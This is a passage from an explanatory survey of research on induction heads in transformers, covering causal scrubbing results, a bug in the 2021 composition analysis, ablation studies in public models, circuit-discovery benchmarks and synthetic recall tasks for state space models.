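Redwood Research then tested the circuit much more thoroughly with a method called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some of its internal values don't matter. *Causal Scrubbing* proposes replacing those values with ones from a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave as before.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied the method to one two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads and one previous-token head by inspecting attention patterns, then measured the model's loss at tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads processed an unrelated text, so a full explanation of the heads had to account for the 0.053 difference.

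Under the simple account, an induction head's queries and values should come only from token embeddings, and its keys only from the previous-token head. Scrubbing everything else from the queries left 51 per cent of the gap recovered, compared with 79 per cent for the keys and 90 per cent for the values. Scrubbing all three at once left 35 per cent recovered, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

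The researchers then relaxed the account in stages. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered at each stage, for each input separately and for all three together.

| Version of the account | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Induction heads also read other first-layer heads, using those heads' average attention to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
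| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token run unaltered | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Those three heads treated, in the queries, as if they attended only to the current token; previous-token head averaged again | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Exceptions added for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

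The largest gain came from accounting for other first-layer heads. Many of these heads attend partly to the current token, so they predictably change how the stream represents it, and an induction head can learn to read the changed representation. This makes the circuit more complicated than the textbook diagram, but the head still compares the current token with a record of an earlier token's predecessor.

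Using the last three tokens is a bigger change, because it alters what the head matches on. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head at a later "urs" can find the earlier "ley" more reliably if it also matches the "D" before each "urs".

The previous-token head also departed from its usual pattern on some tokens. In "I've", it attended from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe, and at full stops it often attended more than usual to the current token. A crude rule for such cases raised the total from 86 to 89 per cent.

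The version that recovered 91 per cent is not necessarily the best explanation, because it leaves several heads untouched and so explains little about what they do. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters would recover 100 per cent and explain nothing. The final version recovers slightly less than 91 per cent but is more informative because its claims are more specific.

Redwood's researchers concluded that the simple account was "quite incorrect" for these heads. They also said that they had described the experiment to some of the 2022 paper's authors, who guessed the result roughly correctly, so Anthropic's researchers evidently knew that the simple account was incomplete. Even so, Redwood's researchers tested the account with an experiment that could have refuted it, found that it partly failed, and worked out much of what was missing. They could do this only because the 2021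 account specified where the queries, keys and values should come from.

The study covers only one model, and the recovered share was lower when the researchers included every token. The model also supplied position information directly to queries and keys, as Anthropic's small models did, so the study can't show how induction works in models such as GPT-2 that store position in the residual stream. Because Scherlis also worked at Redwood, his replication and this study count as evidence from one outside organisation.

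### A bug in the 2021 paper

The original evidence for K-composition included a diagram of how strongly each pair of heads in a two-layer model composed. Elhage and colleagues later found that the diagram was wrong. They credited several readers with reporting typos and broken links, but no outside group with finding this error.

Their measure of K-composition depended on the size, or Frobenius norm, of the product $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. Multiplying the matrices in a different cyclic order, such as $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$, produces a much smaller matrix that is quicker to work with. This shortcut is valid for traces, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace, but it isn't valid for the Frobenius norm. For example, take

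$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $AB$ contains only zeros, while $BA$ contains a single 1. Both have a trace of 0, but the Frobenius norm is 0 for $AB$ and 1 for $BA$. Anthropic's software used the shortcut despite this difference.

The faulty calculation accidentally measured something close to induction. Its result depended on how much the later head built its queries from the subspace that the previous-token head moved data into. An induction head should do this, so the induction circuit stood out and most other composition disappeared from the results. The paper therefore concluded that the model's only significant composition was K-composition with one first-layer head.

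In the corrected diagram, that link is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits Redwood's results well. Scherlis recovered more of the loss by allowing two-token matches, and the scrubbing study's result improved from 62 to 76 per cent when queries and keys could use the last three tokens. The two groups studied different models, one by examining weights and the other by replacing parts of the computation, and both found that some induction heads use more context than the simple account allows. Redwood already had some reason to look for this, though, because the 2021 paper had suggested that some heads match further back.

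### Induction heads in public models

There is now evidence of induction heads in many models from outside Anthropic. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which are useful for this because their maker, EleutherAI, released copies from throughout training. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of performance on a task, then scored the heads in that set for induction and several other behaviours.

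One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and another was to complete a year so that a war ended after it began. In most of the models Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads emerged soon after the model had seen 2 billion tokens. This is close to the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens over which Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning develop in Anthropic's models. Tigges and colleagues rescaled the scores within each model, so their result shows when the behaviour appeared but not whether it was equally strong in every model.

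They also found that the heads doing a job can change during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names into the answer after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a series, faded late in training just as a different head took over. The steps of the name task stayed much the same. Induction heads, sometimes with heads that detect duplicate tokens, passed information to a second set of heads, whose output determined which name a third set copied. A list of heads from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one, even if the model still solves the task in the same way.

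*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) reports a more direct check of behaviour in eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The highest induction score in each model ranged from 0.869 in Pythia-70M to 0.978 in Pythia-160M, while a random head would score about 0.011. The paper is a single-author preprint, mostly about another subject, and it presents this result as confirmation of earlier work. The result is still useful because anyone with one consumer graphics card could repeat the measurement, and the scores are too far above chance for the result to depend on the cutoff for counting a head as an induction head.

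Neither study tests whether the heads work through previous-token heads. Both would have come out much the same if induction used some other circuit.

### When two heads count as the same

A head's number means little outside its own model. Heads in a layer run in parallel and their order is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 in one model to match head 5 in another. Trott proposes five axes on which components in different models could correspond:

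- **Function.** They do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position.** They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development.** They appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation.** They interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration.** They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

He considers function the only strictly necessary axis, because different systems often do the same thing in different ways. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case that two circuits are really alike. He thinks induction heads already do well on the first four axes, and that they do so on relation by definition, because an induction circuit includes a previous-token head.

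This last point holds only under the 2021 account. Most researchers now identify induction heads by their behaviour, which shows what a head does but not how it relates to other heads, and most replications test nothing further.

Trott tested position and development using previous-token heads. He took four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differed in random seed, and ran them on ten stories of about 1,000 words at 16 points in training. He scored each head by its average attention to the previous token:

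$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

Strong previous-token attention tended to emerge at nearly the same point in training, around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation. The trajectories of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, against 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the attention appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

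Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Position varied even more across model sizes, although there was some tendency to peak in the middle layers. The results on position also changed when Trott measured attention in another way, but the results on timing did not.

The timing result is somewhat weaker than the correlations suggest. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, even if one rises rather later. Pythia also has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 950 would look simultaneous. All the models learned from the same data, which could explain much of the agreement. Anthropic's models are a partial check on this, since induction appeared in them after a similar amount of text.

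The 2021 account requires only that the previous-token head be in an earlier layer than the induction head, so the inconsistency in position is not much of a problem for it. The more important gap is that Trott measured where heads attend, not what they write or which later heads read it. His study shows that one part of the induction circuit appears reliably in Pythia models, but not that induction heads use it.

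### The link to previous-token heads in larger models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has the best weight-based evidence from models with MLP layers. It found that Pythia's induction heads have stronger K-composition with previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do. This shows that the heads are connected as the mechanism requires, but it doesn't show whether induction fails when the previous-token heads are missing.

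*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests this by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measuring how often the model's top prediction correctly continues a synthetic repeated pattern. As a control, it removes randomly chosen heads instead.

| Model | Original accuracy | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
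| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing previous-token heads reduced accuracy to nearly zero in all three models, as the 2021 account predicts. But accuracy was never above 5 per cent before the removal, which is surprisingly low for models that should be good at continuing repeated text. In OLMo 1B, removing random heads raised accuracy by more than removing previous-token heads lowered it. In OLMoE, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 3.5 of the original 4.8 points, so most of the drop after removing previous-token heads may have had nothing to do with those heads in particular. Only the Pythia result is reasonably clean. In that model, the previous-token heads and the heads selected for induction didn't overlap, and removing either set stopped the model from continuing the pattern.

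Weight-based and ablation evidence both support the link in Pythia, and there is detailed evidence for it in two-layer models. For the much larger models in current use, the link is still mostly an extrapolation. It probably holds for most of them, though heads other than previous-token heads could supply the same information less directly.

### What models lose without induction heads

Experiments that remove induction heads have produced seemingly contradictory results, which can be reconciled by comparing how many heads each group removed. Saldaña Ulloa removed only the top-scoring head and compared the drop in performance on a synthetic copying task with the drop from removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and statistically significant in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. The significant results all had a p-value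 of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 comparisons.

Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven because an MLP in that model has about 16 times as many weights as a head. The result still shows that copying does not depend on attention alone, so Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction heads play a causal part.

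*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the top five induction heads reduced how much a model's predictions improve when random text repeats. The models lost as much as 63.7 per cent of this improvement, but GPT-2 Medium lost only 4.7 per cent and GPT-2 Large 3.6 per cent. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, and the paper attributes the small effects to other heads compensating. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* similarly found that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had minimal impact on prompts that contained patterns.

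Removing all the induction heads is far more damaging. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this in three models that had to predict synthetic sequences from context. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three. This is good evidence that the two smaller models need induction heads as a group for this kind of task, though the task suited induction heads.

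Compensation by other heads would explain why removing a few heads does so little in some models, but not why GPT-2 is so resistant. Size can't be the whole reason, because OPT-125M is about as large as GPT-2 Small and its performance dropped the most when one head was removed. The Q-composition version of induction doesn't easily account for it either, since OPT also stores position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 may have more heads that can take over, which researchers could check by removing its induction heads one by one until it stopped benefiting from repetition.

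## Induction as a test for new methods and architectures

Researchers also use induction as a benchmark for new methods and architectures. Interpretability researchers check whether a new method finds the circuit that earlier researchers found. Architecture researchers test only the behaviour, checking whether a new kind of model can continue a pattern it has seen just once.

### A known circuit as a positive control

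Nobody knows the right answer in a new model, so interpretability methods need a positive control, a network known to contain the mechanism, just as a new blood test is tried on samples known to contain the disease. If a method misses the mechanism there, the method is at fault. Methods also need a negative control, a network without the mechanism, where detecting it would be a false positive.

Induction is simple and occurs in nearly every language model that researchers have examined, which makes it an attractive positive control. However, the behavioural test only produces a list of heads, and a complete answer would also specify the connections between them. Redwood's causal scrubbing study showed that the textbook diagram left out much of what the induction heads in one small model did.

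### Automated circuit discovery

Working out which connections between a model's components matter for a behaviour is a slow part of circuit research. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates it with an algorithm called ACDC, which runs the model on text that shows the behaviour and on corrupted text that doesn't. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces what passes along each connection in turn with the value from the corrupted text. If the model's predictions barely change, it deletes the connection permanently.

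ACDC measures the change in predictions with the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities, $P$, and the pruned model's, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. If there were only two tokens, and pruning changed their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.23. ACDC deletes a connection if doing so raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold leaves a larger circuit.

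Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on six behaviours. For five of them, they had a complete circuit and could check each connection against it. They had no complete circuit for induction, so they used the full model's predictions as the reference and looked for the smallest set of connections that still reproduced them.

The model had two attention layers of eight heads and no MLP layers, the same design that Redwood's researchers had scrubbed. Conmy and colleagues ran it on 40 passages of 300 tokens that contained sequences of the form A B … A B, and measured the divergence only where the model had to predict the second B. Counting each head's queries, keys and values separately, the model has 305 connections:

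- 48 from the token embeddings to the inputs of the 16 heads
- 48 from those inputs to the heads' outputs
- 192 from first-layer heads to the inputs of second-layer heads
- 17 from the heads and the embeddings to the model's output

On the same count, the textbook circuit with one previous-token head and two induction heads takes about 20 connections.

ACDC was compared with two methods adapted from research on shrinking networks, one that learns which components to keep and one that ranks them by estimated importance. For circuits of more than 20 connections, ACDC was slightly better and gave all the best trade-offs between size and divergence. One circuit, found with a threshold of about 0.56, included the two induction heads and the previous-token head that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified in this model.

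ACDC therefore passed the positive control, although a model with 16 heads is an easy test. It did better on induction when it tested the heads in each layer in increasing numerical order, which is a bad sign because head numbers are arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues also did part of the work at Redwood, so the result does not independently confirm the mechanism.

As a negative control, Conmy and colleagues scrambled the model's weights so that it could no longer do induction. All three methods then matched the original model's predictions much less well, as they should. But the two older methods still matched them to some extent, mainly when they replaced activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted text. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that those methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

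### Indirect object identification

The standard test for methods of finding circuits is now indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 of its 144 heads, including induction heads. Tigges and colleagues studied the same task in the Pythia models.

Unlike induction, IOI has a published circuit in a public model that connects the input to the output. Conmy and colleagues turned this circuit into a reference list of 1,041 connections. In their main example, ACDC found nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Across a range of thresholds it scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss heads that work against the right answer.

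*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this result as the automatic rediscovery of complete circuits. That is too strong for IOI, where the method recovered only nine of the 26 heads. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-drawn circuits used for comparison probably include some unnecessary connections and leave out some important ones.

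*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark with leaderboards for comparing interpretability methods. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, synthetic multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The team chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. It also included the two less-studied tasks because repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that do well only on those tasks. Induction has also been studied extensively, but it isn't one of the four tasks.

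One result from Mueller and colleagues shows why it is useful to test methods on a model whose circuit is already known. They scored each method by how closely its circuits reproduced the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method that tests each connection exactly scored 0.02, while random circuits scored 0.75. They also trained a model to contain an IOI circuit they had specified in advance, so they knew every connection in it. On that model, where a higher score is better, the same method scored 0.28 and random guessing scored 0.44. The two models differ, and the method ran on fewer examples because it is slow, so the scores don't prove that its GPT-2 circuit is wrong. But they do show that a method can find circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour very well and still do worse than chance at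 finding the known connections in another.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark. In that competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well for finding circuits.

Induction could fit the benchmark's format. Changing the B in A B … A to another token would change the right answer, which gives the contrasting input that the scoring requires. Induction is probably absent because it is an easy test and because researchers have no agreed list of its connections in any large public model. They still use induction heads for informal checks, as when they compared the readings from methods described earlier with induction scores or with documented heads in GPT-2. A new method should still be able to find induction heads, but researchers now use IOI to rank methods.

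### The synthetic task for new architectures

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models (SSMs) avoid this by summarising everything so far in a state of fixed size, $x_i$, which they update with each new input, $u_i$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

This is cheaper for long texts, but the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

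In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two synthetic tasks, one of which they named after the induction head, to find out why SSMs trailed transformers on language. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer versions of two older SSM designs (S4D and Gated State Spaces), their own design (H3) and attention.

| Task | Sample input | Answer | Length | Vocabulary | Chance | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
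|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | a b c d e ⊢ f g h i … x y z ⊢ | f | 30 | 20 | 5.0 | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a | 2 | 20 | 10 | 25.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Despite its name, the induction head task is a less faithful test of induction than associative recall. Its trigger is always the special symbol ⊢, so a model can learn in training to store whatever follows that symbol. An induction head has to work for any token A, and associative recall comes closer to this because any of several keys may appear at the end.

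H3 was designed to remember earlier tokens and to compare tokens across a text, the two abilities that Fu and colleagues thought the older SSMs lacked. Each H3 layer computes queries, keys and values, then shifts the keys along the sequence so that each value can pair with an earlier token's key. If the shift is exactly one position and the state forgets nothing, the output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_{j-1})\, v_j$$

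On the input "a 2 c 4 a", the H3 layer stores the value of "2" with the key of "a", the value of "c" with the key of "2", and so on. At the final "a", the query matches the stored key for "a" and retrieves "2". Because the layer also performs the function of a previous-token head, Fu and colleagues could construct weights that solve associative recall with a single layer.

H3 also did well on real text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.9 for S4D. However, Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both synthetic tasks but better on real text (24.0), so the synthetic scores didn't rank all the models correctly.

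*Mamba* (2023) introduced another SSM and extended the induction task to much longer sequences. The researchers trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. The table gives percentage accuracy at five of those lengths. The attention models differ in how they encode position. Hyena, like Mamba, does not use attention.

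| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions | 100 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Attention, rotary positions | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 5.5 | out of memory |
| Attention, xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

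Chance is about 6 per cent, so by 16,384 tokens every model except Mamba was guessing. The paper attributes Mamba's success to remembering the relevant token and ignoring everything after it. In its simplest form, Mamba's update uses a gate, $g_t$, that depends on the input:

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

If the gate is 1 for the token to remember and 0 for all later tokens, the state $h_t$ holds that token indefinitely. If the gate were 0.001 instead of 0 for the later tokens, only about 37 per cent of the stored value would remain after 1,000 tokens.

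Retaining one token for a million steps is impressive, but it is only part of what induction requires. *Mamba* illustrates the task by predicting "Potter" after a second "Harry". But the test's vocabulary has only 16 tokens, so in the longest sequences every ordinary token would occur thousands of times, followed by different tokens. The test must therefore have used a rare trigger, presumably a special symbol like the one in H3's version, so the model would have had only one token to remember.

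### Many lookups in one text

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) showed that success on the older tasks could be misleading. The team trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, among which they count H3, Hyena and RWKV. Gated convolutions could solve the usual form of associative recall perfectly at most lengths, but they predicted real text less well than attention did.

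To find out why gated convolutions did worse than attention, Arora and colleagues separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. Each of these completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but was uncommon in training. They made up only 6.4 per cent of all tokens but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between the two architectures. At about 360 million parameters, H3's loss on these tokens was 0.88 higher than attention's. Given their share of all tokens, this contributed about 0.056 to an overall gap of 0.09, or roughly two-thirds of it. A 70-million-parameter attention model predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

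The older task had missed this weakness because each input contained one question, always in the same place, and used a small vocabulary. Real text may require several lookups at unpredictable points. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which a model reads a list of pairs and then has to answer for many of the keys:

| | |
|---|---|
| Pairs | A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 |
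| Questions | A ? C ? F ? E ? B ? |
| Answers | 4, 6, 1, 2, 3 |

The test used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention models solved the task at every length with vectors of only 64 numbers, while gated convolutions needed vectors that grew at least in proportion to sequence length. H3's formula adds all its stored pairs together, which may partly explain this. Keys of $d$ numbers can point in at most $d$ fully separate directions, so with more than $d$ pairs, a query starts to retrieve a mixture of values.

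MQAR is also closer to the 2022 behavioural test for induction heads, in which a sequence of random tokens repeats. The model must do a new lookup for each token in the second copy, so handling one special trigger isn't enough.

Arora and colleagues then tested whether recall caused the gap on real text. They added attention to three layers of a simple gated-convolution model with about 360 million parameters, and applied it only to tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a model that used attention throughout. When they applied attention to randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94. This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures an ability that matters for language modelling.

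Researchers still use synthetic data to look for weaknesses in these designs. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) does this for Mamba and cites Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads.

### Whether the task tests the mechanism

Mamba has no attention heads, so its perfect score on a task called "induction heads" can't show that it contains any. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) supports this point with a proof that some SSM can always give the right answer when the final token has appeared exactly once before, as in "a c b d e c", where the answer is "b". The proof concerns what an SSM can represent, and a real one might not learn it in training.

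Failing the task doesn't rule out induction heads either. The attention models in the Mamba experiment scored perfectly at 256 tokens, where they presumably relied on induction heads, but close to chance at 16,384. A test that these models fail and an SSM passes measures how well a solution extends to longer sequences, not whether a particular circuit exists.

Architecture researchers can reasonably reply that they need a test of behaviour. If passing required a QK circuit, every design without attention would fail by definition, making the comparison pointless. Arora and colleagues could trace most of the gap to recall only because they measured the same behaviour in every architecture. This is a good defence of the benchmark, but it means these results neither confirm nor challenge the account of how transformers do induction, since H3 and Mamba would have the same scores even if K-composition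 turned out to be wrong.

The task also draws less on the 2021 and 2022 papers than its name suggests. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to research from 1969, which supports the view that some of the shared vocabulary renamed older ideas. The induction head papers added a reason to think that the task mattered. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues as arguing that abilities like these account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, a claim that is still disputed. The measurements on real text in *Zoology* give a reason to use the task that does not depend on this claim.

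Hybrid models let researchers test the behaviour and the mechanism together, because they keep a few attention layers among layers that need less compute. Researchers could look in the attention layers for heads that match prefixes and copy, then check what supplies information about the preceding token. A convolution could supply this as well as a previous-token head could. If it did, the model would have an induction head in the 2022 sense without the two-head circuit described in 2021.

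## Whether theory and training studies built on one another

Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, as Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. This gave theorists a specific phenomenon to explain, and several groups have since studied it in small models trained on simplified tasks. To judge whether these groups built on one another's results, we need to look at what each took from earlier work.

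### The phase change and the smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This fall was less than 0.15 nats early in training. It grew to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A fall of 0.4 nats means that the model assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th, on a geometric average, compared with 1.16 times for a fall of 0.15 nats. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change.

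The training loss has a small bump at the same point. Everywhere else, its fall steadily slows. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the bump. Individual predictions also changed in the way induction heads would change them. On the opening of Harry Potter, one model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

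To go beyond observation, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction would be easier to learn. A normal key describes only the token at its own position, which is why induction takes two layers. In the smeared-key architecture, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0, the key at B in the text A B … A is A's key. A head at the second A can then find B by looking for a match with A, without help from an earlier layer. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.5, the score for B is the average of the query's match with B's original key and its match with A's.

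With smeared keys, which give every head access to the previous token, in-context learning developed in one-layer models and developed earlier than usual in models with two or more layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains what this result adds to an ablation. Removing a head from a finished model shows that in-context learning depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. The experiment still has a weakness, since access to the previous token could help with things other than induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and left open whether they account for all in-context learning in larger models.

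### Which part of the circuit forms first

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, designed a task that mixes general knowledge with information from context. Their sequences had 256 characters. Most characters followed one another with frequencies taken from Shakespeare, which a model can memorise. Each sequence also had a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed from one sequence to the next. To predict it, a model had to find what had followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. Two-layer models predicted these characters with over 99 per cent accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

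The researchers then simplified the two-layer model by freezing most of its weights at random values. This left three matrices to learn for induction. One directs the first layer's attention to the previous token, one matches the current token with what the previous-token head has recorded, and one turns the attended token into a prediction. They treated each matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ as a sum:

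$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^T$$

If the $u$ vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying $W$ by $u_3$ returns $v_3$, because every other term is zero. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so one matrix can store many pairs with little interference. In the matching matrix, each pair links a token's embedding with the altered copy of it that the previous-token head writes. This is the K-composition of the 2021 framework, written so that researchers can count how many of the right pairs each matrix has learned at any point in training.

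The three matrices depended on one another during training. While Bietti and colleagues kept the output matrix frozen for the first 300 steps, the two attention matrices learned nothing. The output matrix, however, could learn even while attention was spread evenly over the whole text. After a trigger has appeared once, its correct successor is certain to be somewhere in the text, while other characters need be no more common than usual. A head that copies evenly from the whole text therefore slightly favours the right answer, and once copying works, attending to the right place improves the prediction. The second layer's attention matrix was easier to learn first than the first layer's. In a simplified setting, Bietti and colleagues also showed that one training step on each matrix, in the order output, second layer, first layer, is enough to produce the circuit.

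The researchers needed the earlier work because they used the two-head circuit to determine which pairs each matrix should contain. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) then used their result as a premise. It analyses the same kind of task, with triggers and output tokens, and works out how the first-layer matrix learns, assuming the output matrix is already trained.

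### Why the change is abrupt

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used a classification task to study why the change is sudden, which the order of learning doesn't explain. The model is given eight items, each followed by its label, and then a ninth item from the same class as at least one of the eight. It has to choose the ninth item's label from 32 options, either by memorising the label for each class or by taking the label from the context. Chan and colleagues had already found, with a 12-layer model, which kinds of training data favour each solution. Reddy reproduced their main findings in a model with two attention layers and one head in each.

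Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly, because the model learned to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32. That alone raises accuracy from about 3 to 12.5 per cent. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100 per cent, just as the model began attending to the previous token and to the correct label.

Reddy next replaced the two attention layers with a model of an induction head that had only two adjustable numbers. One, here called $p$, sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it. The other, $m$, sets how strongly the final item attends to a matching record. The reduced model still responded to changes in the training data as the full model did. To analyse it, Reddy also reduced the classifier to one number, $c$, for how strongly it favours the labels it receives. With $N$ pairs in the context and $M$ possible labels, the loss is:

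$$\ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = c\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p + N}$$

All three numbers start at 0. Changing $p$ then has no effect because $m$, which multiplies it, is 0, and changing $m$ has no effect because $c$ is 0. Only $c$ affects the loss, which initially falls by $(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$ per unit of $c$. With 32 labels and eight pairs, that is $24/(32 \times 17)$, or about 0.044. So $c$ grows slowly while the model learns to favour labels in the context. As $c$ grows, $m$ and $p$ begin to affect the loss, and each makes the other more useful, which produces the jump.

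The formula also predicts that if every possible label appears in every context, $M$ equals $N$ and the slope for $c$ is 0 too, so training has no slope to follow at the start. When Reddy tested this case in the reduced model, only two of six runs learned to use the context properly. The full model was also unreliable.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated the parts by experiment. Their models saw two labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then a third picture that matched one of them. As in Reddy's task, the models got stuck guessing among the labels in the context, which gave 50 per cent accuracy here, before suddenly improving to 99.99 per cent. To find out which parts caused the delay, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they held some of the model's activations from the start of training at the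 values a perfect component would produce and let the rest learn as usual.

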